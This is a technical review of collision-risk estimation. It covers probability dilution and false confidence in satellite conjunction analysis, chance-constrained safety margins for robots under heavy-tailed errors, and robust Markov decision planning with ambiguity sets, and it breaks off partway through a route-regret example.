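Suppose tracking data predict that two satellites will miss each other by $d = 1$ km, and they collide if their centres come within $R = 20$ m, their combined radius. If the position uncertainty is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ along each of the two axes that matter, and $s$ is much larger than $R$, the collision probability is approximately

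$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2s^2}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2}.$$

As $s$ grows, the exponential rises because a predicted miss of 1 km becomes weaker evidence that the objects will actually miss. The fraction falls because the probability spreads over a larger area, so less of it lies within the 20 m circle. The product peaks at $s = d/\sqrt2$, or 0.71 km here, where $P_c$ is about 1.5 in 10,000. At 7.1 km, it is 4 in a million. NASA's usual threshold for moving a satellite is 1 in 10,000, so worse tracking data would change the recommendation from moving the satellite to taking no action.

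Engineers call this probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that it leads to a more serious problem, which they call false confidence. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, $P_c$ can't exceed about $R^2/2s^2$. When the uncertainty $s$ is ten times the combined radius $R$, an analyst will always compute at least a 99.5% probability of a miss. Such ratios are normal, since satellites are metres across and position uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) gives a simplified version of the problem, in which the data point to a collision but adding noise is enough to make the computed probability favour a miss.

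A lower alarm threshold stops helping when the uncertainty is too large. Balch and colleagues calculated how often a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA used for high-risk events, would flag two satellites heading for a direct collision. It would flag 91% of these cases when the uncertainty was 10 times the combined radius and 65% when it was 20 times. Above about 34 times, or 170 m for a combined radius of 5 m, it would flag none.

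Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any true value of an unknown quantity, and almost any continuous probability distribution computed from data, some false claim will very probably receive a very high probability. Their proof uses a tiny region around the true value. The claim that the value lies outside this region is false, but it gets nearly all the probability because the region is so small. This is harmless if the region has no practical importance, but in a satellite conjunction the region represents a collision. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the problem matters.

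They propose drawing a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. With regions of four standard deviations, this caps the collision rate at 0.227% of conjunctions. The cap assumes Gaussian, unbiased errors, so heavy tails could break it. An overlap does not mean a collision is likely, and they advise operators to gather more tracking data before manoeuvring if there is time.

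### Replies to the false-confidence argument

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree about the problem but propose instead calculating how often two objects that pass exactly at the collision distance would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the one observed. For the 1 km example, the two approaches give very different results.

| Standard deviation in each axis | Computed collision probability | Chance that a collision course would give an estimated miss of 1 km or more |
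|---|---|---|
| 0.2 km | 2 in 100 million | 4 in a million |
| 0.71 km | 1.5 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 7.1 km | 4 in a million | 99% |

The last column always rises with uncertainty. Its 99% means that the data give almost no evidence against a collision, not that one is likely. Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a collision distance of 2. The standard method gave higher confidence in a miss as the noise increased. Their method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of simulated datasets, at every noise level.

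Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this guarantee covers only one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2". When the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 still tends to receive high confidence. They concede that operators care only about the one-sided question, so this objection matters less for collisions than for other uses.

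NASA's conjunction team objected on practical grounds in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019). The paper accepts that a low collision probability based on poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. It compares this to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, where they are probably not side by side but nobody has checked. It still recommends acting only on clear evidence of danger, because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks. Operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which makes up about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite.

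They also counted the extra manoeuvres, using about 11,000 past conjunctions of 12 NASA spacecraft. One day before closest approach, 33 of the events with diluted probabilities exceeded the normal threshold. Another method, which shrinks the assumed uncertainty until the probability peaks, flagged 75 events. It would give a probability of 1.5 in 10,000 for the 7.1 km case above. A version of the overlap rule with 95% confidence regions flagged 335 events, about ten times as many as the normal threshold.

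Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, analysed warnings from October 2018 to December 2023. At altitudes of 600 to 800 km, each spacecraft had about one event a year above the normal threshold, and about one more in which dilution changed the decision. As a compromise, operators could investigate that extra event individually. A three-standard-deviation overlap rule would have flagged about 78 events per spacecraft per year. These figures measure only the burden on missions, because collisions are too rare to show how many each rule would miss.

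Part of the disagreement comes from what the collision probability means. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that the standard formula assumes every miss distance and direction in the encounter plane is equally likely before any tracking. If that assumption were true, 4 in a million would be the correct long-run collision rate among passes that look like the 7.1 km case, though the rare pass that did end in a collision would still fall below the threshold. If the assumption is false, even that rate may be wrong. Morris and colleagues therefore caution against adding up these probabilities to predict how often satellites will collide.

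The same arithmetic applies to a delivery robot on a pavement. Suppose the robot expects a cyclist to pass 2 m away, and they collide if their centres come within 0.5 m. With a standard deviation of 1.4 m in each direction, the collision probability is 2.3%. If fog raises the standard deviation to 5 m, the probability falls to 0.5%. A planner with a 1% limit would then allow a manoeuvre it had previously rejected, because the robot is less certain where the cyclist will be.

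## Safety margins under different tail assumptions

A planner has to convert an error distribution into a distance to keep the delivery robot clear of a wall. Planners usually start from a chance constraint, which requires that the plan break a safety limit with probability at most $\epsilon$. The safety margin is the distance the robot keeps from the limit to satisfy this constraint. A Gaussian overbound for satellite navigation has to cover errors of every size, whereas a safety margin depends on a single point in the tail. The location of that point can still vary greatly with the assumed distribution.

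### From a risk limit to a distance

Suppose a robot plans to drive along a line at distance $d$ from a wall. Its sideways error $e$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the robot hits the wall if $e$ exceeds $d$. The constraint $P(e>d)\le\epsilon$ holds if $d\ge k\sigma$, where $k$ is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability $\epsilon$. For a Gaussian, $k$ is the $1-\epsilon$ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 2.33 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

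If the planner knows only the mean and variance, it has to guard against every distribution that has them. Write $z=e/\sigma$ and choose any $t\ge 0$. Whenever $z\ge k$, the square $(z+t)^2$ is at least $(k+t)^2$, so

$$P(z\ge k)\le\frac{E\left[(z+t)^2\right]}{(k+t)^2}=\frac{1+t^2}{(k+t)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=1/k$, where it equals $1/(1+k^2)$. This is Cantelli's inequality. Setting the bound equal to $\epsilon$ gives the moment-based margin,

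$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}.$$

No smaller margin covers every case, because one distribution reaches the bound exactly. At $\epsilon=0.01$, that distribution gives an error of $9.95\sigma$ with probability 1% and $-0.1\sigma$ otherwise. Few sensors behave like that. Assuming that the error distribution has a single peak excludes this case and reduces the margin to $\sqrt{4/(9\epsilon)-1}$ for $\epsilon \le 1/6$. The worst case is then a spike with a long, flat tail on one side.

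The table gives each margin in standard deviations. The last column shows what happens if a planner uses the Gaussian margin but the errors follow the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Risk limit $\epsilon$ | Gaussian | Student-t | Single peak | Mean and variance only | Actual risk with the Gaussian margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0.65 times the limit |
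| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 1.4 times |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 21 | 31.6 | 6.4 times |
| 0.0001 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 67 | 100 | 38 times |

The Gaussian margin is slightly larger than necessary at $\epsilon = 5\%$, slightly too small at 1%, and far too small at 0.01%. The moment-based margin is safe at all three levels, but at 1% it is almost four times what the Student-t errors require. When $\epsilon$ falls by a factor of ten, the moment-based margin grows by a factor of about 3.2, the Student-t margin roughly doubles, and the Gaussian margin grows by less than one standard deviation.

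Computing the moment-based margin also requires the true variance. With a tail index of 3, a variance estimated from data is unreliable because a few extreme readings dominate it. With an index of 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the formula gives no finite margin.

### A corridor that some planners cannot enter

Suppose a robot has to pass through a corridor with 1.2 m free on each side. Its position error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the limit is 1% for each wall. The Gaussian margin is 0.47 m and the Student-t margin is 0.52 m, so the robot can pass easily under either assumption. The single-peak margin is 1.32 m and the moment-based margin is 1.99 m, so no path exists under either of these. With the moment-based margin, the robot could enter only if the standard deviation fell to 0.12 m.

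With a stricter limit, the Gaussian becomes the dangerous choice. At 1 in 10,000, it gives a required margin of 0.74 m, so the robot enters. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution, the robot would need 2.56 m, and no path meets the limit. Even on the centre line, the chance of an error beyond 1.2 m in either direction is about 0.19%, nearly ten times the 0.02% that the two limits allow together.

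Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020) found the same loss of routes in simulations for *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*. They planned paths across one cluttered map with a 5% risk limit, first with Gaussian margins and then with moment-based ones. The moment-based margins did not increase computational complexity, but the planner gave up narrow gaps beside and below the goal. Renganathan and colleagues compared maps of the planned paths but gave no collision rates, so it is unclear whether the abandoned gaps were dangerous.

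An engineer can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to past errors and use its quantile as the margin, though extrapolation makes this margin uncertain. Other methods aim for a margin between the Gaussian and moment-based ones by modeling the errors in more detail or by working from samples.

### Gaussian mixtures

Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, at a mean distance of 1.5 m from its centre and with a standard deviation of 0.2 m on each side. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, so its 1% margin extends 3.5 m from the centre. A mixture of two Gaussians reduces the margin to 1.9 m and assigns almost no probability to the cyclist being in the middle.

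Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025) built a planner on this idea in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*. It applies a Gaussian margin to each component and chooses the components' risk limits so that their weighted average is $\epsilon$. The planner needs each component's weight and enough samples to estimate its mean and covariance. An optional correction widens the margins to allow for estimation errors.

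Ren and colleagues tested their planner on two junctions from nuScenes, a set of recordings of real traffic, using a neural network to predict where other cars would go. The limit on collisions was 5% over a four-second plan. Every version of the planner failed to find a path with a single Gaussian for each car, but all of them found one with mixtures, and between 0.004% and 0.33% of outcomes then broke the constraint. These rates were measured on 100,000 new predictions from the same network, so they don't account for manoeuvres that the network never predicts.

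Gaussian mixtures typically fail because they are missing a component. For example, a mixture that models a cyclist going left or right, but not stopping, gives too little probability to the space in between, so the safety margin doesn't cover it. A mixture's tails are also Gaussian, so one that fits well at the 1% level can be far too narrow at the 1-in-10,000 level.

### Corrections from higher moments

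A standard approximation, the first-order Cornish–Fisher expansion, adjusts the normal quantile $q$ for skewness $\gamma$, the average cubed error in standard deviations:

$$k\approx q+\frac{\gamma}{6}(q^2-1).$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the 1% margin rises from 2.33 to 2.69 on the long side and falls to 1.96 on the short side.

Burnett and Boone (2026), in *Analytic Non-Gaussian Confidence Boundary Method for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Control*, use this correction for a spacecraft orbiting a small asteroid. The position uncertainty starts Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. Over about 24 hours, orbital motion stretches and bends it into a banana shape. The method starts from the usual Gaussian ellipse, bends it along its long axis, and shifts the two ends by the skewness correction. It calculates the amount of bending from the third and fourth moments, which can be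 obtained from a small set of calculated trajectories without random simulation.

The spacecraft had to arrive inside a box, with at most a 1% risk of landing beyond each of the six faces, which allows up to 6% of arrivals outside the box. In 5,000 simulated arrivals, 7.8% landed outside when the planner used the ellipse, exceeding that limit, while 1.7% did when it used the bent boundary, which is within the limit.

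In this test, the dynamics distorted the distribution, and there was no heavy-tailed noise. For any symmetric distribution, however heavy its tails, the third moments are zero, so both corrections vanish and the boundary reverts to the Gaussian ellipse. The Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment. Burnett and Boone restrict the method to distributions that depart only mildly from a Gaussian.

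### Wasserstein ambiguity sets

An ambiguity set is the set of distributions that a planner guards against. The moment-based margin uses the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. A Wasserstein set instead contains all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability can be moved to turn one into the other.

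Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *U-OBCA*, use a Gaussian reference and a radius $\theta$ of 0.001, measured in standard deviations. The worst distribution in this set takes errors that fall just short of the margin and pushes them out to it. If $q$ is the Gaussian margin and $Q(s)$ is the Gaussian probability of exceeding $s$, the new margin $k$ satisfies

$$\int_q^k\bigl(\epsilon-Q(s)\bigr)\,ds=\theta.$$

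With $\theta=0.001$, the margins for limits of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 are 2.6, 4.4 and 14 standard deviations. They are close to the Student-t margins of 2.6, 5.9 and 12.8 only by coincidence, since the Student-t lies about 0.22 from the Gaussian with the same variance, which is 220 times the radius $\theta$. A set large enough to contain the Student-t would require a margin of about 25 standard deviations for the 0.01 limit. This is larger than the moment-based margin because the larger set also includes distributions with much greater variance.

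The method therefore needs a mean, a covariance and a radius, and the radius is the hardest to justify. Wang and colleagues point out that their assumption always holds if the radius is large enough, but a large radius can make the method very conservative. They estimated the position error of their real robot, a motorised wheelchair, from 200 readings. These are enough to estimate a variance, but too few to learn much about errors that occur once in a thousand readings.

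### Sampled scenarios

A scenario planner samples possible futures from a prediction model and looks for a plan that is safe in all of them. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each scenario contains the path of every nearby pedestrian for the whole planning period. The predictions can have any distribution that the planner can sample from.

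The guarantee depends on how many scenarios influence the plan. If the planner draws $S$ scenarios and only $n$ of them hold the solution in place, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the collision probability is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{\beta}{S\binom{S}{n}}\right)^{1/(S-n)}.$$

With ten influential scenarios and 99% confidence, 1,000 samples guarantee a risk of at most 6.4%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 8,900 samples, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 118,000. Finding the influential scenarios used to require solving the problem again with each scenario left out, which is too slow for a moving robot. De Groot and colleagues identify them during the optimisation, which took about 13% as long as the older method in a small example with 1,000 scenarios.

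A single outlier can leave no feasible plan, because the plan has to avoid every sample and an extreme draw can place a pedestrian on top of the robot. The method handles this by drawing extra scenarios and removing the most restrictive ones. Even when a feasible plan exists, scenario plans can be cautious. On the nuScenes junctions, an earlier scenario planner had no violations, but its cost in the first scene was −1.6, compared with −11.0 for the basic mixture planner. Lower cost is better and mostly reflects more progress along the road.

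The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the planner samples, so extra scenarios cannot correct a prediction network whose tails are too light.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from ranked past errors. Suppose the robot has recorded $K$ errors, and the next one is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the $K+1$ errors is equally likely. The next error then has a probability of at least $j/(K+1)$ of being no larger than the $j$-th smallest past error. To meet a limit $\epsilon$, the planner uses

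$$j=\lceil(1-\epsilon)(K+1)\rceil.$$

With 20 past errors and a 10% limit, $j$ is 19, so the margin is the second-largest error. A 1% limit needs at least 99 past errors, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. With fewer past errors than the limit needs, no finite margin has the guarantee.

The method makes no assumption about the tail, but the margin depends on which extreme errors happen to be in the dataset. With 99 errors and a 1% limit, the margin is the largest error recorded. If the errors follow the Student-t, that maximum falls between 1.9 and 5.8 standard deviations in 80% of datasets, which gives a margin between 0.38 m and 1.16 m in the corridor. The 1% guarantee is an average over all the datasets the robot might have collected, so a robot whose largest recorded error is unusually small will run a risk above 1% for as long as it uses that margin.

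In *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026) apply conformal prediction to a robot whose learned controller steers it back towards a planned path. They simulate 20 runs and give each a score that bounds how far the robot strays. The score accounts for both the noise and any failure of the controller to pull the robot back. The planner then uses the 19th-smallest score to set the distance between the path and the obstacles.

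The method was tested on a simulated car with a 10% limit on the chance of failure at each time step. The comparison planner fitted a Gaussian to the noise and approximated the car's motion as linear. The table gives the highest failure rate at any step over 200 runs.

| Noise | Conformal margin | Gaussian and linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 10% |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | 1.5% | 20.5% |

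Planning took 1.7 seconds on average with the conformal margin and 104 seconds with the comparison method. D'Silva and Tsukamoto attribute the Gaussian planner's failures to heavier tails and nonlinear motion, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Both kinds of noise are also light-tailed in the strict sense, and uniform noise has no tail.

In a second test, a small drone flew among obstacles 15 times and always stayed within its predicted region. Fifteen successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, so they cannot confirm the 10% limit. For this test, the researchers drew the calibration noise from a Gaussian fitted to earlier flights, which saved them from flying many calibration runs but reintroduced the Gaussian assumption that conformal prediction is meant to avoid.

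Changing conditions are the usual cause of failure, because errors on dry pavement and on ice are not exchangeable. A weighted version of the method tolerates some difference if the engineer can bound it, but D'Silva and Tsukamoto acknowledge that in practice nobody knows the bound in advance.

### Simplified shapes

A planner can stay too far from obstacles even if its noise model is perfect. Many planners replace vehicles and obstacles with circles or ellipses to simplify the calculation. U-OBCA keeps their real outlines as polygons. Wang and colleagues compared it with five planners that account for uncertainty but use ellipses.

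| Test | U-OBCA | Planners using ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated corridors, success rate | 97% | 82% to 84% (four planners) |
| Same corridors, average time | 11.9 s | 12.9 to 13.6 s |
| Real lane 2.5 m wide, success in 10 runs each | 100% | 100% |
| Same lane, average time | 32 s | 40 to 42 s |
| Same lane, closest distance to an obstacle | 0.30 m | 0.67 to 0.72 m |
| Real parking space, success in 10 runs each | 100% | 0% |

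The parking result comes mostly from geometry. The wheelchair was 0.6 m wide and the gap between two parked bicycles was 1.1 m, which left 25 cm on each side. If a planner replaces the wheelchair and each bicycle with the smallest ellipse that contains its rectangular outline, the ellipses take up about 23 of those 25 cm, leaving about 2 cm for noise. The combined position error had a standard deviation of about 5 cm, so a 1% margin would be roughly 11 cm with a Gaussian and 13 cm with the Wasserstein set. Either margin would fit with the rectangular outlines, but not with the ellipses.

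These results provide little evidence about heavy tails because the simulated noise was Gaussian. One of the ellipse-based planners also guarded against a set of distributions, but it failed to park, as the others did. Using polygons also takes more computing time. In the real lane, U-OBCA took 0.56 seconds per plan, compared with 0.43 to 0.49 for the other planners.

### Risk split across time steps

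A risk limit that applies separately to each moment of a journey does not limit the risk of the whole journey. In a simulated parking test with 100 time steps, the U-OBCA planner used a 1% limit for each obstacle at each step, and 2.9% of the 1,000 trials ended in a collision. With a 10% limit, 13% did. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 98.6% of trials.

The standard remedy is to divide the total risk among the steps and obstacles. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the plan as a whole stays within the limit. Ren and colleagues divided their 5% risk limit equally among the time steps and the other cars, which helps explain why violations were at least 15 times rarer than the limit allowed. De Groot and colleagues point out that the sum keeps growing as a planner checks the same path at more moments,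 even though the real collision risk hardly changes. Their scenarios avoid this problem because each one covers the whole path and counts once, however many steps it makes unsafe.

Moment-based margins grow especially fast when the allowed risk is split. In *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control*, Renganathan, Safaoui and colleagues (2022) allowed a 10% risk for a plan of up to 1,000 steps. That leaves 1 in 10,000 per step, or a margin of 100 standard deviations, even before the risk is divided among obstacles. They could still find a path because they planned for noise with a variance of only $10^{-7}$, and none of 1,000 simulated runs collided at that variance. When they raised the variance to $10^{-3}$ without changing the plan, 551 runs collided under Laplace noise and 495 under Gaussian noise. The wrong variance caused far more collisions than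 the shape of the distribution did, and a moment-based margin does not protect against a wrong variance.

Suppose the delivery robot spends ten seconds in the corridor and checks its position ten times a second, with a 1% limit per wall for the whole passage. Splitting the risk equally allows 1 in 10,000 for each of the 100 checks. The Gaussian margin rises from 0.47 m to 0.74 m, and the robot still fits. The Student-t margin rises from 0.52 m to 2.56 m, and the moment-based margin from 1.99 m to 20 m. If the errors at different checks are independent, the equal split is almost exactly right. But if the robot enters with an error that barely changes during the ten seconds, the 100 checks are effectively one, and the original 0.52 m is enough for Student-t errors. A planner that splits the risk would then refuse a corridor the robot could safely use, even with the correct error distribution.

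## Worst-case planning and lost mission reward

A safety margin helps keep a system within one limit at one moment, but a delivery robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it can do next. Its mission reward is the total value it collects over the task, minus costs and penalties. A planner that guards against the worst case at every decision can lose much of that reward, even when the worst case is no longer plausible.

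### The worst-case value update

Planners often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. In state $s$, the robot takes action $u$, receives reward $r(s,u)$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,u)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The value $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from $s$ if it acts optimally, and a planner finds it by repeating the update

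$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_u\Bigl[r(s,u)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,u)\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with an ambiguity set $\Theta$ of candidate models. For each action, the planner finds the candidate $\theta$ that gives the lowest value, and then picks the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_u\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\Bigl[r(s,u;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,u;\theta)\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

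Suppose the robot can climb a steep shortcut or take a detour. The shortcut earns 10 points if the robot gets up and loses 50 if it slips and gets stuck. The detour always earns 4. The robot slips 1% of the time on a dry slope and 20% of the time on ice, so the shortcut earns an average of $0.99\times10-0.01\times50=9.4$ points when dry and $-2$ when icy. A planner that assumes a dry slope takes the shortcut, while a robust planner with both models in its set takes the detour because it compares the options by their worst-case averages.

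Now suppose 30 other robots climb the slope without slipping. That result is about 600 times more likely on a dry slope than on ice. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of ice is now about 1 in 600, and the shortcut is worth almost 9.4 points on average. The robust update uses only the list of candidates, not this probability, so as long as ice stays on the list, the planner takes the detour and gives up 5.4 points per delivery. The robot also learns nothing about the slope on the detour, so taking it can keep the robot from collecting the evidence that would lead it to take the shortcut.

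The update can also combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a route follows two streets. In a north wind, the robot loses 10 points on the first street and 2 on the second. In a south wind, it loses 2 and then 10, so the route loses 12 points in either wind. The update picks the worst wind separately for each state and action, so it predicts a loss of 20, and the planner chooses a detour that loses 15. This separate choice is called rectangularity, and planners accept it because it lets them solve the problem one state at a time.

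### Three planners on simulated surveillance flights

Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, measured how much reward is lost by planning with a fixed ambiguity set. They simulated an uncrewed aircraft that surveys 12 locations on a grid, alternating between sensing at one location and moving to a neighbouring one. Each location has one of three threat models, and the aircraft doesn't know which. The threat model determines how informative each of four sensing actions is and how often that action lets the threat detect the aircraft (an exposure). The reward includes the value of the observations and a bonus for visiting neglected locations, minus penalties for sensing, movement and exposure.

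The nominal planner uses the threat model that is currently most likely at each location. The fixed worst-case planner plans for the worst of all three models throughout the flight. The adaptive planner also starts with all three, but narrows the credible set of models at each location as observations arrive. After each observation, it multiplies each model's probability by the likelihood of that observation under that model, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It drops any model whose probability is below a pruning threshold, and if one model passes a higher threshold, it keeps only that one. With thresholds of 1% and 95%, for example, probabilities of 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% would leave two models in the set.

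Choi and Li ran each planner 100 times, first for 2,000 steps with Gaussian threat models and then for 3,000 steps with Gaussian mixtures and a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution.

| Threat models | Planner | Observation reward | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adaptive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Gaussian | Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Gaussian | Fixed worst case | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
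| Mixture and log-normal | Adaptive | 7,335 | 77 | 4,417 |
| Mixture and log-normal | Nominal | 8,415 | 109 | −154 |
| Mixture and log-normal | Fixed worst case | 3,210 | 88 | −1,998 |

Despite its caution, the fixed worst-case planner had more exposures than the adaptive one in both experiments. In the Gaussian experiment, it always chose the sensing action that is safest when the threat is unknown. Each threat has a different action that suits it better, and the adaptive planner could use that action once it had identified the threat. It therefore gathered more information with fewer exposures. This result depends on the design of the simulation, which rewards a planner for identifying threats correctly.

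In the Gaussian experiment, the average credible set shrank quickly over about the first 500 steps and eventually reached one model at every location. It shrank more slowly with the mixtures because their distributions overlap more. Smaller sets also reduce computation. The adaptive planner took 32 milliseconds per step, compared with 47 for the fixed worst-case planner and 22 for the nominal one.

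The drawback of always planning for the worst case is clearer in longer flights. Choi and Li also ran 8,000-step flights with the Gaussian models, ten for each planner and network. On the original grid, the adaptive planner averaged 103 exposures, the fixed worst-case planner 365 and the nominal planner 442. Subtracting the 2,000-step averages leaves roughly 64, 275 and 201 exposures, respectively, for the last 6,000 steps. The nominal planner had learned enough by then to be exposed less often than the fixed worst-case planner. The adaptive planner had the highest total reward on all 13 networks, which had 9 to 40 locations.

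Total reward is a poor measure of the value of safer behaviour because it includes the bonus for visiting neglected locations. Under the published weights, fewer exposures account for about 10,000 points of the 17,600-point gap between the adaptive and nominal planners in the Gaussian experiment, and at most about 1,800 points of the 4,600-point gap in the other experiment. Most of the rest must come from the bonus.

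The two experiments also can't show how much reward is lost because of non-Gaussian noise. Choi and Li cut the immediate penalty for an exposure from 50 points to 10, raised the penalties for its lasting effects, and lengthened the flights. Any of these changes could have affected the totals. None of the planners replaced a heavy-tailed error with a Gaussian approximation, so the results measure only the reward lost to fixed caution. They provide little evidence about rectangularity, because the threats did not affect movement and each location had its own independent threat.

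### When an outlier removes the right model

The true threat model was always among the three candidates, and the adaptive planner knew the exact distribution of observations under each. Its guarantee depends on these conditions. The worst-case value is certain to be a lower bound on the expected reward only while the true models remain in the credible sets, and under Choi and Li's rule, the planner never restores a model it has dropped.

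A Gaussian likelihood makes this mistake much easier. Suppose two candidate models predict readings with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The first is correct, but an outlier gives a reading of 8. With Gaussian likelihoods, this reading favours the wrong model by a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. If the two models were equally likely before, the planner immediately and permanently drops the correct one. With Student-t likelihoods (3 degrees of freedom, variance 1), the factor is only 3.1 and the wrong model's probability rises to 76%, so the planner would normally keep both models. An adaptive planner therefore needs a realistic tail in its observation model even more than a fixed one does, because it uses that tail to decide which models to rule out.

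### How large an ambiguity set should be

Often the engineer has only a sample of past rewards, not a short list of models. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2026) ask how to estimate an action's mean reward from $n$ independent samples so that the estimate is rarely too high but no lower than necessary. They allow any non-negative reward distribution, including one with infinite variance.

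Their answer is an ambiguity set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The data give each reward $x_i$ a weight of $1/n$. An alternative distribution gives it a weight of $q_i$, and can put any leftover probability on rewards that are not in the data. The set contains every alternative for which

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{1}{nq_i}\le r,$$

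and the estimate is the lowest mean in the set. Solving this problem gives weights of the form $q_i=\eta/\bigl(n(x_i+\nu)\bigr)$, where the constants $\eta$ and $\nu$ depend on the data and on $r$. A reward therefore adds at most $\eta/n$ to the estimate, however large it is.

The engineer sets the radius to $r=\lambda/n$. Van Parys and Zwart prove that if $\lambda>1$, the probability of overestimating the mean is at most $(e\lambda\ln n+e^2)\,e^{-\lambda}$ for every non-negative distribution. With 100 samples, $\lambda=7.7$ gives $r=0.077$ and keeps this probability below 5%.

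The table applies this radius to two cases of 100 deliveries. In the first, every delivery earns 1 point, and in the second, a single delivery earns 101. The variance penalty subtracts $\sqrt{2r}$ sample standard deviations from the mean. For non-negative rewards, the simplest Wasserstein set lowers the mean by only its radius, here 0.1.

| Estimate of the mean reward | All earn 1 | One earns 101 |
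|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wasserstein set | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Variance penalty | 1.00 | −1.90 |
| Kullback–Leibler set | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The Wasserstein estimate includes the full effect of the outlier. The variance penalty overcompensates so much that one excellent delivery makes the estimate negative, even though every delivery earned at least 1 point. The Kullback–Leibler estimate rises slightly.

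The same differences appear as the sample grows. Van Parys and Zwart simulated rewards from a Pareto distribution, a pure power law, with tail index 3 and mean 1.5, using a Wasserstein radius of 0.096 and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.011. By the single-big-jump rule, the Wasserstein estimate from 10,000 samples still overestimates the mean about once in 90,000 trials, while their bound on the probability of an overestimate with the Kullback–Leibler estimate is below $10^{-44}$. The variance penalty also controls overestimates, but its chance of greatly underestimating the mean falls only as a power of the sample size $n$. For the Kullback–Leibler estimate, that chance falls exponentially, at the same rate as for the plain sample mean. Truncating large rewards works about as well in theory, but the engineer has to know in advance a bound on one of the distribution's moments.

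Van Parys and Zwart also prove that, for heavy-tailed rewards, no estimator with the same guarantee for every distribution can be appreciably less conservative than the one based on the Kullback–Leibler set. As the sample grows, any such estimator becomes almost certain to be no higher than a Kullback–Leibler estimate with a slightly smaller radius.

The result applies only to rewards with a known minimum, and it addresses only the risk of overestimating them. A mission with large possible losses qualifies if the engineer can name the worst outcome, but that outcome then strongly affects the estimate. With $r=0.077$, the worst distribution in the set can put up to 7.4% of its probability on that outcome. If a delivery could lose 1,000 points, 100 deliveries that each earned 1 would give an estimate of about −73. This caution has some basis, since 100 trials without a failure are compatible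 with a failure rate of 3% even by the simple $3/n$ rule. The estimate becomes less cautious with more deliveries, because $r$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

### Planning for every set size at once

A learned predictor often comes with no reliable error bound, so the engineer can't justify any particular radius for the uncertainty set. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) avoids choosing one. At each radius, a decision's adversarial regret is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could achieve. The method picks the decision that keeps this regret small at every radius, and the engineer can allow more regret at larger radii.

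Suppose the robot can choose among three routes, with these worst-case travel times in minutes:

| Route | Forecast correct | Forecast badly wrong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Side streets | 14 | 30 | 5 |
| Detour | 25 | 25 | 15 |

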